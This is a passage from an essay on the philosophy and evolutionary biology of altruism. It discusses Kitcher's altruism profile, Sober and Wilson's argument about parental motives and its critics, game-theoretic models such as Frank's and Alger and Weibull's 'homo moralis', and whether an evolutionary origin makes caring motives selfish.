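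It also leaves open whether she cares at all. In *Kitcher's Revolutionary Reasoning Inversion in Ethics*, Clavien compares a version of this formula that Kitcher published in 2011 with those of economists. Some economists multiply the other person's welfare by a number β and add the result to the actor's own welfare. For the pizza, sharing equally is then worth 7 + 7β and taking everything is worth 10, so sharing is worth more when β is above 3/7, the same threshold as θ = 0.7. But economists may use β only to summarise what people choose, which concerns behavioural altruism. If A shares in order to get dinner tomorrow, the same β may predict her choice. Kitcher means his weights to describe what goes on in her mind, and his fourth condition rules her out as an altruist.

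### The altruism profile

Kitcher describes five ways in which people's altruism varies. Intensity is the weight a person gives to other people's wishes. Range is the set of people toward whom she is altruistic, and scope is the set of situations in which she is. Discernment is her ability to see how her actions will affect others, and empathetic skill is her ability to work out what they want or what trouble they are in. Together these make up her altruism profile.

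A woman might be willing to give her sister a kidney but ignore her neighbours. At work she shares her lunch with colleagues but never the credit for a project. She would be sorry to learn that her piano keeps the man downstairs awake, but it has not occurred to her that it might. Her concern for her sister is high in intensity, but her range is narrow, her scope at work covers food but not credit, and her discernment is poor. Asking whether she is an altruist is therefore not much use. Another person might care a little about everyone, and there is no obvious way to say which of them is more altruistic.

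The profile also distinguishes failings that can lead to the same behaviour. If A gives B's wishes as much weight as her own but wrongly thinks he has already eaten, she may take the whole pizza. Someone who gives B's wishes no weight will take it too. Only A would act differently if told that B is hungry.

Clavien thinks Kitcher's account is far richer than the usual one, which traces an action to a single desire and judges whether the action is altruistic by what that desire is for. The usual account leaves out caring emotions and how willingness to help varies with things like physical distance. Kitcher also allows for emotional altruism, in which someone's feelings change in response to another's situation. This requires less thought than adjusting one's desires, so a wider range of animals may be capable of it.

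These are good reasons to prefer a profile when describing people, but they do not settle the dispute about egoism, because whether anyone meets the fourth condition is still a yes-or-no question. An egoist can accept everything Kitcher says about how helping varies and still insist that nobody ever meets it. If the egoist is right, nobody has any altruism for a profile to describe.

### Three hard cases

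Suppose Tom gives his new flatmate half his pizza because he wants her to like him. If he wants this because people who like him do him favours, he fails Kitcher's fourth condition. But he may want to be liked for its own sake. In the solitary counterpart, his choice would not affect her, so he could not win her affection by sharing. It is unclear whether the wish to be liked is one of his solitary desires. If it is not, Tom meets all four conditions, which seems wrong, because he would have been just as happy to win her over with a joke. Kitcher could avoid this result by counting any standing wish Tom has about himself as a solitary desire, whether or not he could act on it in the solitary counterpart. May's test is simpler here. Tom's desire is not altruistic, because it can be satisfied without benefiting his flatmate.

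Wanting to be the rescuer oneself is a harder case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Stephen Stich and his colleagues find it hard to classify the desire "that I myself be the one" to relieve a friend's suffering, and conclude that egoism and altruism are both somewhat vague. May, however, gives the example of Nate, who sees a car flip over, trapping a woman called Brenda, and runs to help. Others are nearby, but Nate's final desire is that *he* help her. May argues that this desire is altruistic because it can be satisfied only if Brenda benefits, whether or not Nate does.

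May is right that the desire is incompatible with egoism, provided that Nate is not after glory or a sense of his own importance. But it is an odd kind of concern, because if another driver pulls Brenda out first, she is safe and Nate's desire is frustrated. If this were his only desire concerning her, he would have reason to push the other driver aside. Most real rescuers presumably also want the victim to be safe, whoever saves her, and would step back for a paramedic. Kitcher's account allows for this difference, since Brenda wants to get out and probably does not mind who helps her. A desire that someone rescue her is closer to her wishes than a desire that Nate rescue her, though both are closer than a desire to drive on.

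Kitcher's account has more trouble with people who want what is bad for them. A man who is trying to stop drinking begs two friends for whisky. One had been looking forward to finishing the bottle himself, but he sees how badly the man wants it and hands it over, expecting nothing in return. This friend meets all four conditions. The other would normally have left the bottle alone, but pours it down the sink because she is worried about the man's health. Her concern moves her desire further from his, so she fails the second condition. If altruism is a final desire for another's good, she is clearly an altruist, and it is much less clear that the first friend is.

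This is difficult partly because philosophers disagree about what a person's good is. If it is getting what they want, the whisky does the man some good, though probably less than staying sober would. Clavien describes Kitcher's altruists as responding to others' "wants and needs", and here the man's wants conflict with his needs. We could fix this by replacing his present wishes with those he would have if he were thinking clearly. That gives the right answer about the whisky, especially if he had asked his friends the day before to refuse him.

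A motive can be altruistic even when the person is wrong about what would benefit someone else. A father may push his daughter into law school against her wishes, sure that she will thank him later. If he wants her to flourish for her own sake, his motive is altruistic even if she would have been much happier as a carpenter. His failings are in discernment and empathetic skill, and he may also have no right to decide for her. But if he would be disappointed to learn that she was flourishing as a carpenter, his motive was probably to have a lawyer in the family.

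## Sober and Wilson's argument that selection favours real concern

Selection favoured parents who looked after their children, but more than one motive could produce that care, as with the father who gets up at night. A parent could want the child's good for its own sake, or could be a hedonist who feels good when the child does well and bad when the child does badly. In the last chapter of *Unto Others*, Sober and Wilson ask which kind of motive selection was more likely to produce, and conclude that it probably did not make us pure egoists. They argue against hedonism in particular because they think it is the hardest form of egoism to refute.

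### Two ways to avoid oxygen

Sober and Wilson start with an organism that has no motives, a marine bacterium that oxygen would poison. It could have a sensor for oxygen, a sensor for depth that lets it swim down to where there is usually less oxygen, or both. Some real bacteria use an indirect method. They carry chains of magnetic particles that line them up with the Earth's magnetic field, which leads them down towards the mud. A magnet held the wrong way round will send them up towards the oxygen.

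Sober and Wilson predict which design will evolve by considering availability, reliability and efficiency. Availability matters because selection can make a trait common only if some ancestors already had it. Many mammals would be safer with green fur, but none grows it. Reliability is how often the design produces the right behaviour, and efficiency is how much energy it takes to build and run.

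Two principles concern reliability. According to the Direct/Indirect Asymmetry principle, a sensor for what matters is more reliable than a sensor for something that merely tends to go with it, provided that the two things do not always go together and both sensors detect their own targets equally well. Suppose each of the bacterium's sensors is right 90 per cent of the time, and depth is a correct guide to oxygen 90 per cent of the time. The depth sensor is then right about oxygen in 82 per cent of cases (0.9 × 0.9, plus 0.1 × 0.1 for the cases where two errors cancel out). But an oxygen sensor that was right only 75 per cent of the time would be worse than the depth sensor.

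According to the Two-is-Better-than-One principle, two sensors together are more reliable than either alone. This holds only if each sensor improves the bacterium's chances by itself, the two fail at least partly independently, and they don't interfere with each other.

### A child under the ice

Suppose a parent sees her child fall through the ice on a pond. A hedonist parent does whatever she believes will bring her the most pleasure and the least pain. An altruist parent does whatever she believes will be best for her child. A pluralist parent has both motives, and either can move her to act.

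All three must first realise that the child is in danger. In the altruist, this belief leads straight to a rescue. In the hedonist, it must first cause distress, or an expectation of distress, which she then acts to relieve or avoid. Her distress, like the bacterium's depth, is an imperfect guide to what matters, because it usually but not always accompanies the child's danger.

The table gives an invented example in which the belief forms with probability 0.95 and each later step succeeds with probability 0.9.

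| Parent | Steps after the child falls in | Chance that the parent acts |
|---|---|---|
| Altruist | Belief, then action | 0.95 × 0.9 ≈ 86% |
| Hedonist | Belief, then distress, then action | 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 77% |
| Pluralist | Belief, then action by either route | 0.95 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.19) ≈ 93% |

Once the pluralist has the belief, the direct route fails with probability 0.1 and the route through distress with probability 0.19. If these failures are independent, both routes fail together less than 2 per cent of the time. A second route cannot help a parent who has not noticed the accident, so the pluralist's success rate cannot exceed 95 per cent.

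The pluralist's advantage shrinks if the routes tend to fail together. If half of the direct route's failures happen because the parent freezes in shock, which also blocks the other route, the pluralist acts in about 90 per cent of cases. If shock causes all of the direct route's failures, she acts in 86 per cent, no more often than the altruist. She could do worse than the altruist if her distress made her panic when she would otherwise have acted.

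The figures also show a weakness in using the Two-is-Better-than-One principle to defend altruism. A hedonist could also have two routes, one through her present distress and another through the guilt she expects to feel later. If each succeeded as often as the single route of the original hedonist, and they failed independently, she would act in about 92 per cent of cases, more often than the pure altruist and almost as often as the pluralist. So the principle is a reason to expect more than one route, but not to expect that one of them will be altruistic.

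### Burned fingers

Sober and Wilson do not think that pain is always a poor guide. When someone touches a hot stove, the events happen in this order:

burn → pain → belief that the fingers are burned

Pain is the direct signal here. A person who pulled her hand away only after forming a belief about her fingers would burn them more badly, so the Direct/Indirect Asymmetry principle favours acting on the pain. With the child on the pond, the order is different:

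child falls in → belief that the child is in danger → distress

A parent has to find out that a child is in danger before feeling distressed by it, because no nerve runs from the child's skin to the parent's brain.

A baby's cry, though, may be unpleasant to hear before the parent has any belief about what is wrong, in which case it works more like the stove. Infants need care more than anyone, so this could be a large exception to the argument. But a baby can be ill and silent, and a parent who wanted only to stop the noise would then do nothing. Even with babies, there would have been some selection for parents who responded to their beliefs about the child.

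### Stich's objection

Stich (2006), in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, finds most of Sober and Wilson's reasons unconvincing. They say that distress will not always follow from the belief that one's child is in trouble. But fear depends on a similar link, since the belief that a tiger is on the path makes us afraid, and the fear makes us run. Selection could in principle have given us a final desire to take cover whenever we believe we are in danger, without fear. We have fear anyway, so Sober and Wilson need to explain why parental care should be different.

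Sober and Wilson also say that it would take "tricky engineering" to make a thriving child more pleasant to a hedonist than chocolate ice cream. Stich replies that fear needs the same kind of adjustment, since a tiger has to frighten us much more than the thought of stubbing a toe as we run away. He credits the philosopher Edouard Machery with pointing out that altruists need this adjustment too, because an altruist has many final desires, and the one for the child's good has to outweigh the others most of the time.

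To support pluralism, Sober and Wilson point to the backup systems on the space shuttle. Stich answers that backups have drawbacks, and that engineered and evolved systems often lack them, as the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* and the damage done by heart disease show. Sober and Wilson give no reason to think that the benefits of a second motive for parental care would outweigh its drawbacks.

Stich takes another of Sober and Wilson's arguments much more seriously. A hedonist mother looks after her son only because she believes it will make her feel better. Suppose she sits up with him through a week of illness and feels worse every day. She may conclude that caring for him does not make her feel better, and then lose her desire to do it. Sober and Wilson say that the desire would survive only if she were "trapped by an unalterable illusion". Stich adds that misleading evidence or an irrational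 theory could also destroy the belief, and that without it she would help her son only by accident. An altruistic mother's desire to help her son does not depend on this belief, so she does not face the same risk.

But Stich thinks selection could have given us such an illusion. Ordinary beliefs are open to revision, because almost any other belief can count for or against them. Minds also seem to contain belief-like states, which he calls sub-doxastic states, that evidence hardly affects. The rules of grammar that linguists attribute to speakers are an example. Someone with a completely mistaken theory of English grammar still speaks English as before. The psychologists Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke think people are also born with assumptions about physical objects, which continue to affect their judgments even after they learn theories that contradict those assumptions.

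If the link between helping one's child and feeling better is a state of this kind, a week of misery will not remove it, and the egoist's desire to help will be as dependable as the altruist's. Sober and Wilson assumed that practical reasoning relies only on ordinary beliefs, but the theory of natural selection does not establish this claim about how the mind is organized. Stich claims only that their argument leaves open the possibility that parents are egoists.

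This is a strong objection, but the parent it describes is a strange egoist. She could be fully convinced that helping her son will never make her feel better, and still want to help him. Her desire outlasts the belief that helping will benefit her, so by the test used earlier it is not instrumental. Stich counts it as instrumental because a hidden link to her own relief produces it. If we accept his classification, he has shown that an egoist can be as reliable as an altruist. But by the earlier test, he has described an altruist whose concern for her child has an unusual cause.

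### Egoists who behave like altruists

Brunero had raised a similar difficulty in *Evolution, Altruism and "Internal Reward" Explanations* (2002). He imagines a mechanism that gives parents the same instructions as the altruist's rule but exists only because following them brings warm feelings and prevents guilt. Selection acts on what parents do, so it could not favour altruism over this mechanism.

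Brunero adds that Sober and Wilson's evolutionary argument conflicts with their claim that psychological experiments cannot settle the dispute over egoism, because a defender of egoism can always explain the results by some hidden reward. If egoists and altruists behave identically, selection cannot favour either, but if altruists are more reliable parents, an experiment could in principle detect the difference. Rosas (2002), in *Psychological and Evolutionary Evidence for Altruism*, also finds Sober and Wilson inconsistent, because he thinks their argument and the experiments they reject rely on the same everyday assumptions about how motives lead to behaviour.

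Sober and Wilson could reply that a difference too small to show up in an experiment with a hundred students may still matter over thousands of generations. That is true, but their argument would then depend on a difference that nobody has measured.

Brunero himself doesn't think that hidden rewards make people egoists. In his example, Alice wants her father to be healthy because she believes this will make her mother happy, so she treats his health as a means to something else. Barry wants his father to be healthy, and having this desire gives him a warm feeling. But Barry need not have any belief about what his desire does for him, so the warm feeling does not show that he wants his father to be healthy in order to get that feeling.

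### Schulz, Garson and the feelings behind desires

Armin Schulz defended Sober and Wilson against Stich in a 2011 paper (cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism*). He concluded that some of Stich's objections rest on a confusion, that the others are too weak to prove all that Stich wants, and that evolutionary theory has still advanced the debate. But in *Altruism, Egoism, or Neither?* (2013), Schulz calls the problem of matching behaviour an impasse and sets out to resolve it.

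In *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, Garson (2016) likewise treats the argument as one piece of evidence to combine with others from psychology and neuroscience. He thinks Stich's fixed link makes the hedonist more reliable, but not quite as reliable as the altruist, because the link is an extra part and a mutation might prevent it from developing. He says even a small difference in fitness can have large effects over a long time.

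The difference could also be too small to matter. In a breeding population of 10,000, chance outweighs selection when the difference in fitness is much smaller than about 1 in 20,000. If mutations disabled the link in only one parent in 100,000, selection would have almost no effect. It is also doubtful that the hedonist has more parts that could fail to develop. Our ancestors presumably wanted pleasure and disliked pain before they had any complicated beliefs about their children. Hedonistic care then requires a new link, while altruistic care requires a new final desire, which a mutation could also disable.

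Garson accepts the argument against ordinary hedonism but defends a view it does not apply to, which he calls reinforcement hedonism. On this view, people can have final desires for all sorts of things, including other people's good, but these desires last only if they are associated with pleasure. The pleasure may come from satisfying the desire or just from imagining it satisfied.

He supports this with work by the neuroscientist Anthony Dickinson. In one experiment, Dickinson gave rats sugar water and made them feel sick a few hours later. The rats still sought out sugar water, and lost interest only when they tasted it again and immediately felt sick. Dickinson's explanation is that feelings adjust the value an animal places on its goals, even though the feelings are not the goal.

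If reinforcement hedonism is true of parents, it weakens Sober and Wilson's best argument. A mother who loved her son for his own sake could also lose her desire to care for him if it brought her nothing but misery, and even the thought of his doing well gave her no pleasure. She would not need to infer that caring for him did not pay. (According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gualtiero Piccinini and Schulz say that desires learned through reward are egoistically produced, even when they are for another's good.)

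The philosopher Peter Carruthers raises a problem for the example of the ice. In *Human Motives* (2024), he argues that feelings of pleasure and displeasure become part of how we represent our options, making them attractive or repulsive even if we do not believe they will bring us pleasure later. In The Brains Blog's *Pleasure and Desire* (2025), he writes that this pleasant or unpleasant component of a desire is what figures directly in decisions. If he is right, the altruist on the pond also acts by way of a feeling. Her route then has as many steps as the hedonist's, contrary to the argument, and with the invented figures her chance of acting falls from 86 to 77 per cent. Carruthers still thinks that genuine altruism exists, because on his account these feelings represent things as good and are not what we ultimately want.

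### Availability and cost

Reliability decides between altruism and hedonism only if altruism was as available to our ancestors and took no more effort. Sober and Wilson say that both conditions held, because the two motives use the same machinery of beliefs and desires and differ only in what the desires are about. As Garson puts it, there is no reason to think that representing "you eat ice cream" takes more effort than representing "I eat ice cream".

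This is plausible, since a hedonist who will feel better only if she helps her child also has to work out what would help, and so needs much of the same knowledge as an altruist. But a creature can represent another's good without having a final desire for it. It may understand that its neighbour is hungry and not care. For altruism to be available, some ancestor must have had a heritable tendency to want another's good for its own sake, and the capacity for such a desire does not show that any ancestor had it. Sesardic's review *Altruism* calls the whole argument a "fragile conjecture" because so little is known about the physical basis of motives.

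The claim about efficiency may be wrong in a way that helps Sober and Wilson. Schulz (2016), in *Altruism, egoism, or neither*, argues that the motives behind helping differ in cognitive efficiency, and that organisms often face pressure to stop being purely egoistic. A parent who wants only her own pleasure has to connect each act of helping to her own feelings, while one who wants her child's good can skip that step. But a parent with a simple habit of helping could skip it too, so pressure away from egoism is not always pressure towards altruism. Adding a second motive may also be less efficient than changing the first, which counts against the pluralist.

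### Concern that raises fitness

Sober and Wilson's argument compares possible designs for a mind, and its result depends on facts about real minds that evolutionary theory does not supply. It therefore does not establish that parents have a final desire for their children's good. Selection would tend to favour altruists if a hedonist's desire to help could easily disappear when helping brought no pleasure and an altruist's could not. If both desires were equally secure, there would be much less selection pressure for either. Stich has since gone further, arguing in *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism* that even if psychological altruism exists, it may have no purely evolutionary explanation.

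The argument succeeds against the idea that selection must have made us egoists. Nobody in this debate has shown that a hedonist would be a better parent than an altruist. The strongest objections show only that a hedonist might be as good.

The argument also does not require parents to sacrifice any fitness, since caring for their children raises it. A mother who crawls out across the ice purely for her daughter's sake is therefore a psychological altruist but not usually an evolutionary one. Sober and Wilson want to extend their reasoning to concern for other members of a group, but that requires a separate explanation of why selection favoured helping them.

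## Models in which selection favours motives other than self-interest

Sober and Wilson's argument is about parents, whose care raises their own fitness whatever its motive. Kindness to business partners and strangers is harder to explain. Since the 1980s economists have studied it with models in which people's preferences evolve. In these models, each outcome has a payoff, which is what it adds to a person's fitness, and a utility, which is how strongly the person prefers it. People choose the option with the highest utility, while selection favours the preferences that bring their owners the highest payoffs. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, trace this "indirect evolutionary approach" to a 1992 paper by Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari.

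Suppose two people have to divide ten coins. One proposes a division, and if the other refuses it, neither gets anything. If the responder wants only coins, she will accept a single coin, so a shrewd proposer will offer her only one. If she hates unfair treatment enough to prefer nothing to an unfair share, a proposer who knows this will offer her five. Her motive is to be treated fairly, but if this preference spreads, it spreads because people who have it get more coins.

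Economists call a person selfish, or *homo oeconomicus*, if her utility is simply her own payoff. Philosophers use "egoist" more broadly. A woman who turns down a profitable fraud because guilt would keep her awake gives up payoff, so she is not *homo oeconomicus*, but she may still be a thorough hedonist and therefore an egoist. So a model in which *homo oeconomicus* dies out does not by itself show that selection favours altruists.

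### A conscience that others can see

The American economist Robert Frank argued that honesty can benefit people if others can detect it. A blush may reveal a lie, but in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, Frank (1987) saw "great advantage in being known to be a blusher" where people need to trust one another. In his 1988 book *Passions Within Reason*, he imagines two people who could open a restaurant together, though each could cheat the other and get away with it. If both are calculating, each expects the other to cheat, and the restaurant never opens. If both would feel too guilty to cheat, and each can see this in the other, they open it and do well. An honest partner loses money whenever she passes up a chance to cheat, but she would not have had a partner without her conscience.

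Anger works in a similar way. Collins (2012) explains in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* that people are less likely to cheat someone who will retaliate no matter how much he harms himself by doing so. So Frank's argument applies to vengefulness as well as honesty, and neither requires a wish to help.

Frank expected honest people and cheats to coexist. In a made-up example, two honest partners earn 5 each and two cheats earn 1 each, while a cheat with an honest partner earns 7 and leaves the partner with nothing. An honest person can pay 1 to check people's characters and find an honest partner, which leaves her with 4. If she trusts whoever she meets, she earns on average 5 times the honest share of the population, which is more than 4 when that share exceeds 80 per cent. Above 80 per cent, honest people therefore stop checking, and cheats earn more than they do. Below 80 per cent,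 honest people check, so cheats can pair only with each other and earn 1 each. The population should settle at about 80 per cent honest.

The example assumes that checking always works. Frank thinks it works well enough because emotions are hard to fake, but Collins points out that many psychopaths appear trustworthy. He suggests that cheats may do badly because people find them out, in which case reputation matters more than visible emotion. Ao and Wu describe a more general worry, which Robson and Samuelson raised in 2011. If signals evolve too, any signal that wins trust will attract mimics until it is no longer informative, and new signals and new mimics may follow one another indefinitely.

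There is some evidence that people can detect cheats. In 1993 Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan had people talk in groups of three for half an hour before playing a prisoner's dilemma. The players knew the game was coming, so they had a reason to deceive one another, but they still predicted one another's choices better than chance. Sparks (2016) reported three more studies of this kind and a reanalysis of all known replications, which confirmed the result. But predicting better than chance may not be enough to keep mimics from spreading.

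People can do well for themselves without aiming to. This resolves the apparent paradox that a reviewer in The New York Review of Books saw in the idea, from Frank's book, that impulsive, emotional people do better for themselves than selfish, calculating ones.

### Cooperating without looking

Critics of Frank objected that someone could evolve to be devoted today and unfaithful tomorrow. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, offer a model that assumes only that nobody can check how demanding a favour will be without others noticing. It does not require people to bind their future selves. The assumption is often realistic, because checking takes time and usually involves asking questions. We think better of a colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper than of one who first asks how many pages it has.

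In their "envelope game", player 1 receives a sealed envelope each round containing her temptation, the amount she would gain that round by defecting. The temptation is low (L) with probability p and high (H) otherwise. She decides whether to open the envelope, and then whether to cooperate or defect. Player 2 sees both decisions and can end the relationship. If he does not, another round follows with probability w. If player 1 cooperates, she gets a and player 2 gets b. If she defects, she gets L or H and he suffers a loss.

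Suppose a = b = 1, L = 2, H = 15, p = 0.9, w = 0.8, and player 2's loss is 12. If player 1 always cooperates and player 2 always stays, the relationship is worth a/(1 − w) = 5 to player 1.

First, let player 2 tolerate looking and leave only if she defects. Player 1 will then look, and she will cooperate in every round only if

a/(1 − w) ≥ H.

Since 5 is less than 15, she will defect when the temptation is high. Player 2 gains 1 in nine rounds out of ten and loses 12 in the tenth, an average loss of 0.3 a round, so he is better off without her.

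Now let player 2 leave as soon as she looks. Once she has opened the envelope the relationship is over, so she may as well defect, which brings her 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 15 = 3.3 on average. She does better to leave the envelope sealed and cooperate, because 5 is more than 3.3. In general, cooperating without looking is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, if

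a/(1 − w) ≥ pL + (1 − p)H.

A player who looks will eventually face the largest temptation, so the relationship has to be worth more than that to keep her loyal. For a player who never looks, it only has to be worth more than the average temptation. When its value lies between the two, as 5 does here, player 2 can trust player 1 only if player 1 does not look.

Player 2 gains nothing directly from player 1's not looking, but Hoffman and colleagues argue that if there is even a small chance that she will look, he does better to pay attention to whether she does. Trust is not guaranteed, because player 1 always defecting and player 2 always leaving is also an equilibrium. Hoffman and colleagues ran simulations from thousands of random starting mixtures, in which successful strategies spread by learning or evolution. Some populations settled on cooperating without looking and others on defection.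 Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak (2015) found in *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* that not looking can also make someone a more attractive partner when the game happens only once.

Hoffman and colleagues conclude that "authentic altruism" is possible, since people who think only of the benefits to others earn more trust, and this can outweigh risks such as martyrdom. But the model only requires player 1 to ignore the cost to herself, not to care about player 2. Someone who keeps promises on principle would also leave the envelope sealed, and so would someone ashamed to be seen counting the cost. Hoffman and colleagues themselves use the model to explain why people admire principled politicians and observe taboos. The model does count against an egoist who calculates her own gain every time, but an egoist who simply felt uncomfortable about looking would do as well as an altruist.

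### Homo moralis

Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, assume that nobody can see anyone else's preferences. In their model matching may be assortative, meaning that people with the same preferences meet more often than they would by chance. Selection then favours people whose utility is

(1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x).

Here x is what the person does, y is what her partner does, and π(x, y) is her payoff. The second term, π(x, x), is the payoff she would get if her partner also did x. Alger and Weibull compare this term to Kant's rule that one should act only on principles one could want everybody to follow. Her degree of morality, κ, runs from 0, where she is *homo oeconomicus*, to 1, where she is *homo kantiensis* and always does what would be best if everyone did it.

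Selection favours a κ equal to the degree of assortative matching, σ. This is the difference p − q from the earlier model of helping, in the case where one of the two types is very rare. To see why, imagine a population in which everyone does y, and a rare newcomer who does x. Her partner is another newcomer with probability σ and an ordinary member of the population otherwise, so her average payoff is

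(1 − σ)π(x, y) + σπ(x, x).

This is the utility function above with κ = σ. People who maximise it already take the action that would give a rare newcomer the highest payoff. If there is only one such action, a newcomer who takes any other will get a lower payoff than they do.

In the 2012 version of their paper, Alger and Weibull calculate σ for several kinds of partner. For siblings and half-siblings who get their preferences from their parents, σ equals Hamilton's r if the parents paired at random. For business partners who learned their values at school, it is the probability that a graduate goes into business with a former schoolmate. The same person may therefore be highly moral with her family and quite selfish in a large market.

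Helping is a simple case. Suppose that each of two people can give the other a benefit b at a cost c to herself. If the partner helps, *homo moralis* gets a utility of b − c from helping and (1 − κ)b from not helping. If the partner does not help, she gets κb − c from helping and 0 from not helping. The difference is κb − c either way, so she helps whenever

κb > c,

which has the same form as Hamilton's rule. The table shows her utility when b is 5, c is 1 and κ is 0.4.

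| | Partner helps | Partner does not help |
|---|---|---|
| **She helps** | 4 | 1 |
| **She does not help** | 3 | 0 |

Her utility is 1 higher if she helps than if she doesn't, whatever her partner does. In the earlier example, which had the same costs and benefits and p − q equal to 0.4, altruists also averaged 1 more offspring than selfish animals. The two differences are equal because her utility function has the same form as the calculation of average fitness.

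### Doing right without doing good

Alger and Weibull contrast *homo moralis* with an altruist, whose utility is her own payoff plus α times her partner's actual payoff. In the helping game the altruist helps when αb > c, so the two behave identically if α equals κ. *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026) cites a related 2023 result that, in symmetric games, Kantian players could nearly always reach the efficient outcomes in which each player does what is best for the others.

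An example that the economist Ariel Rubinstein suggested to Alger and Weibull separates them. Two people each choose A or B. If both choose A, they get 0.5 each, and if both choose B, they get nothing. If they choose differently, the one who chose A gets 2 and the one who chose B gets 1. Three visitors arrive in a country where everybody always chooses A:

- *Homo oeconomicus* chooses B, because 1 is more than 0.5. Her local partner gets 2.
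- An altruist who cares equally about both of them also chooses B, because it gives the highest total.
- *Homo kantiensis* asks what would be best if both of them followed the same policy. The answer is to choose A 60 per cent of the time, at random, so her partner gets only 1.1 on average.

*Homo kantiensis* helps her partner less than a selfish visitor would. She also does worse herself, averaging 0.7 when she could have had 1.

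Her motive therefore seems to be neither a desire for her partner's good nor a desire for her own, even though π(x, x) is her own payoff. *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026), which applies the theory to shopping, describes the Kantian consumer as choosing what would be best for her own payoff if everyone else chose the same. But the others will not choose the same, and if she knows this, she is giving up some of her own payoff for a benefit she will never receive. She is more like the woman who drove her neighbour to the clinic out of duty, who was neither an egoist nor a psychological altruist.

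### Hidden preferences

If matching is random, σ and the favoured degree of morality are both 0. Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001) and Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) had already found that selection tends to favour selfish preferences when matching is random and preferences are hidden. A hidden preference cannot change how other people treat its owner, so it can affect her payoff only through her own choices, and a selfish preference already leads her to make the choice that maximises her payoff.

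But preferences that lead to the same choices as selfishness do equally well, so Ao and Wu say that selection only "weakly" favours selfishness. The result for *homo moralis* has the same limit, since it covers only newcomers who act differently from *homo moralis*.

In Ao and Wu's own model, a preference can survive without affecting what people do. Some people are selfish and others are conditional cooperators, who get extra utility when both players in a prisoner's dilemma cooperate. With the payoffs from the example of honest people and cheats, and an extra utility of 4, a conditional cooperator will cooperate only if she thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that her partner will. If fewer than a third of people are conditional cooperators, everyone defects and earns the same, so selection does not act on the difference between the two types.

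Ao and Wu then let people act through AI agents, including one that can only cooperate. Everyone can see which agent a person has chosen, so a conditional cooperator can reassure others like her by using this one. A selfish person cannot mimic her without giving up the option to defect. Conditional cooperators still lose out, because selfish people with unrestricted agents exploit them, and their numbers fall until nobody wants the cooperative agent. If people may refuse to deal with a partner after seeing his agent, there is an equilibrium in which both types use the cooperative agent and refuse to deal with anyone who does not. Selection against conditional cooperators then stops. Frank's honest people also do well because they can turn cheats away.

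### One utility function, several motives

A utility function describes what a person would choose, and different final desires can produce the same choices. In the example above, where κ is 0.4, three women might all help for different reasons. One wants to do what it would be right for everyone to do. Another wants to avoid the guilt she would feel if she did not. The third wants only her own payoff, but she wrongly believes that her partner has a 40 per cent chance of copying whatever she does. She therefore calculates her expected payoff as 0.6 × π(x, y) + 0.4 × π(x, x), and will make the same choices as *homo moralis* in every game. Only the second and third women are egoists, but selection in Alger and Weibull's model would affect all three in the same way.

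## Whether an origin in selection makes a motive selfish

Suppose that selection did favour people who want others' good for its own sake. A sceptic can accept this and still call their kindness selfish, because of how they came to have it:

1. People have caring motives because, in the past, such motives benefited those who had them, or benefited their genes.
2. Whatever exists because of a benefit is for that benefit.
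3. A motive that is for one's own benefit is selfish.
4. Therefore caring motives are selfish.

This argument is better than the inference from selfish genes to secret calculation, because it doesn't require anyone to calculate. A father may want only that his daughter be safe, and may never have heard of genes. The sceptic argues that he has this desire because it served him.

The biologist Richard Alexander held a view close to this. In *The Biology of Moral Systems* (1987), he wrote that people are "pursuing their own self- (= genetic) interests" whether they know it or not. He said there was "not a shred of evidence" for most people's belief that they sometimes help others at a net loss to their own interests. He admitted that it might seem strange to credit people with interests they are unaware of, but replied that biologists study the interests of animals all the time, and animals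 do not know what their interests are.

### Two meanings of "for"

In step 2, "for" describes a function, as in "hearts are for pumping blood", but in step 3 it describes what someone wants, as in "thirst is a desire for water".

Many philosophers of biology would accept something like step 2. In the 1970s Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is whatever it does that explains why it is there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, he later conceded that this covers too much. If a man grips a live electric pole, the current may stop him from letting go. His grip lets the current through him, which explains why he is still holding on, but that is not what his grip is for. Philosophers usually fix this by saying that a thing's function is the effect for which selection favoured it. On that definition, a caring motive may well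 have the function of spreading genes. But step 3 is true only if "for" describes what the person wants, and steps 1 and 2 are not about what the person wants.

By the same reasoning, hunger would be a desire for grandchildren. Hunger exists because animals that felt it ate, survived and left more descendants, so by step 2 it is for leaving descendants. But a six-year-old who asks for toast wants toast. Alexander similarly says that a hungry man who drives to a restaurant or takes his spear into the bush has the immediate goal of eating. A biologist can also see the man's eating as part of a lifelong effort to build and maintain a body and reproduce with it, but that ultimate explanation is not a description of what he wants.

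The argument would also erase the difference between selfish and unselfish motives. Greed, vanity and kindness presumably all exist because they helped to spread genes. If a desire's function were its real aim, all three would have the same aim, and a man who took the last slice of cake would be no more selfish than one who left it for a friend.

### Whether function decides what a desire is about

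The sceptic can reasonably appeal to some philosophers' view that a mental state's function determines what it is about. If that view is right, the two meanings of "for" are connected, and distinguishing them is not enough to answer the sceptic.

In 1984 the philosophers Ruth Millikan and David Papineau each published a theory that bases the content of mental states on their functions. These theories are meant to explain how thoughts can be mistaken. Suppose you see crumpled paper blowing down the street and take it for a cat. If a thought were about whatever caused it, yours would be about the paper, and you would have made no mistake. Functions leave room for error because a thing can fail to do what it is for. A diseased pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin, even if it secretes none.

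In a later chapter, *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, Papineau says that a desire is satisfied by "that effect which it is the desire's biological purpose to produce", meaning the effect for which some past process of selection favoured the ability to form the desire. Selection favoured parental love because loving parents left more copies of their genes. So it may seem that a mother who wants her son to be safe really wants copies of her genes.

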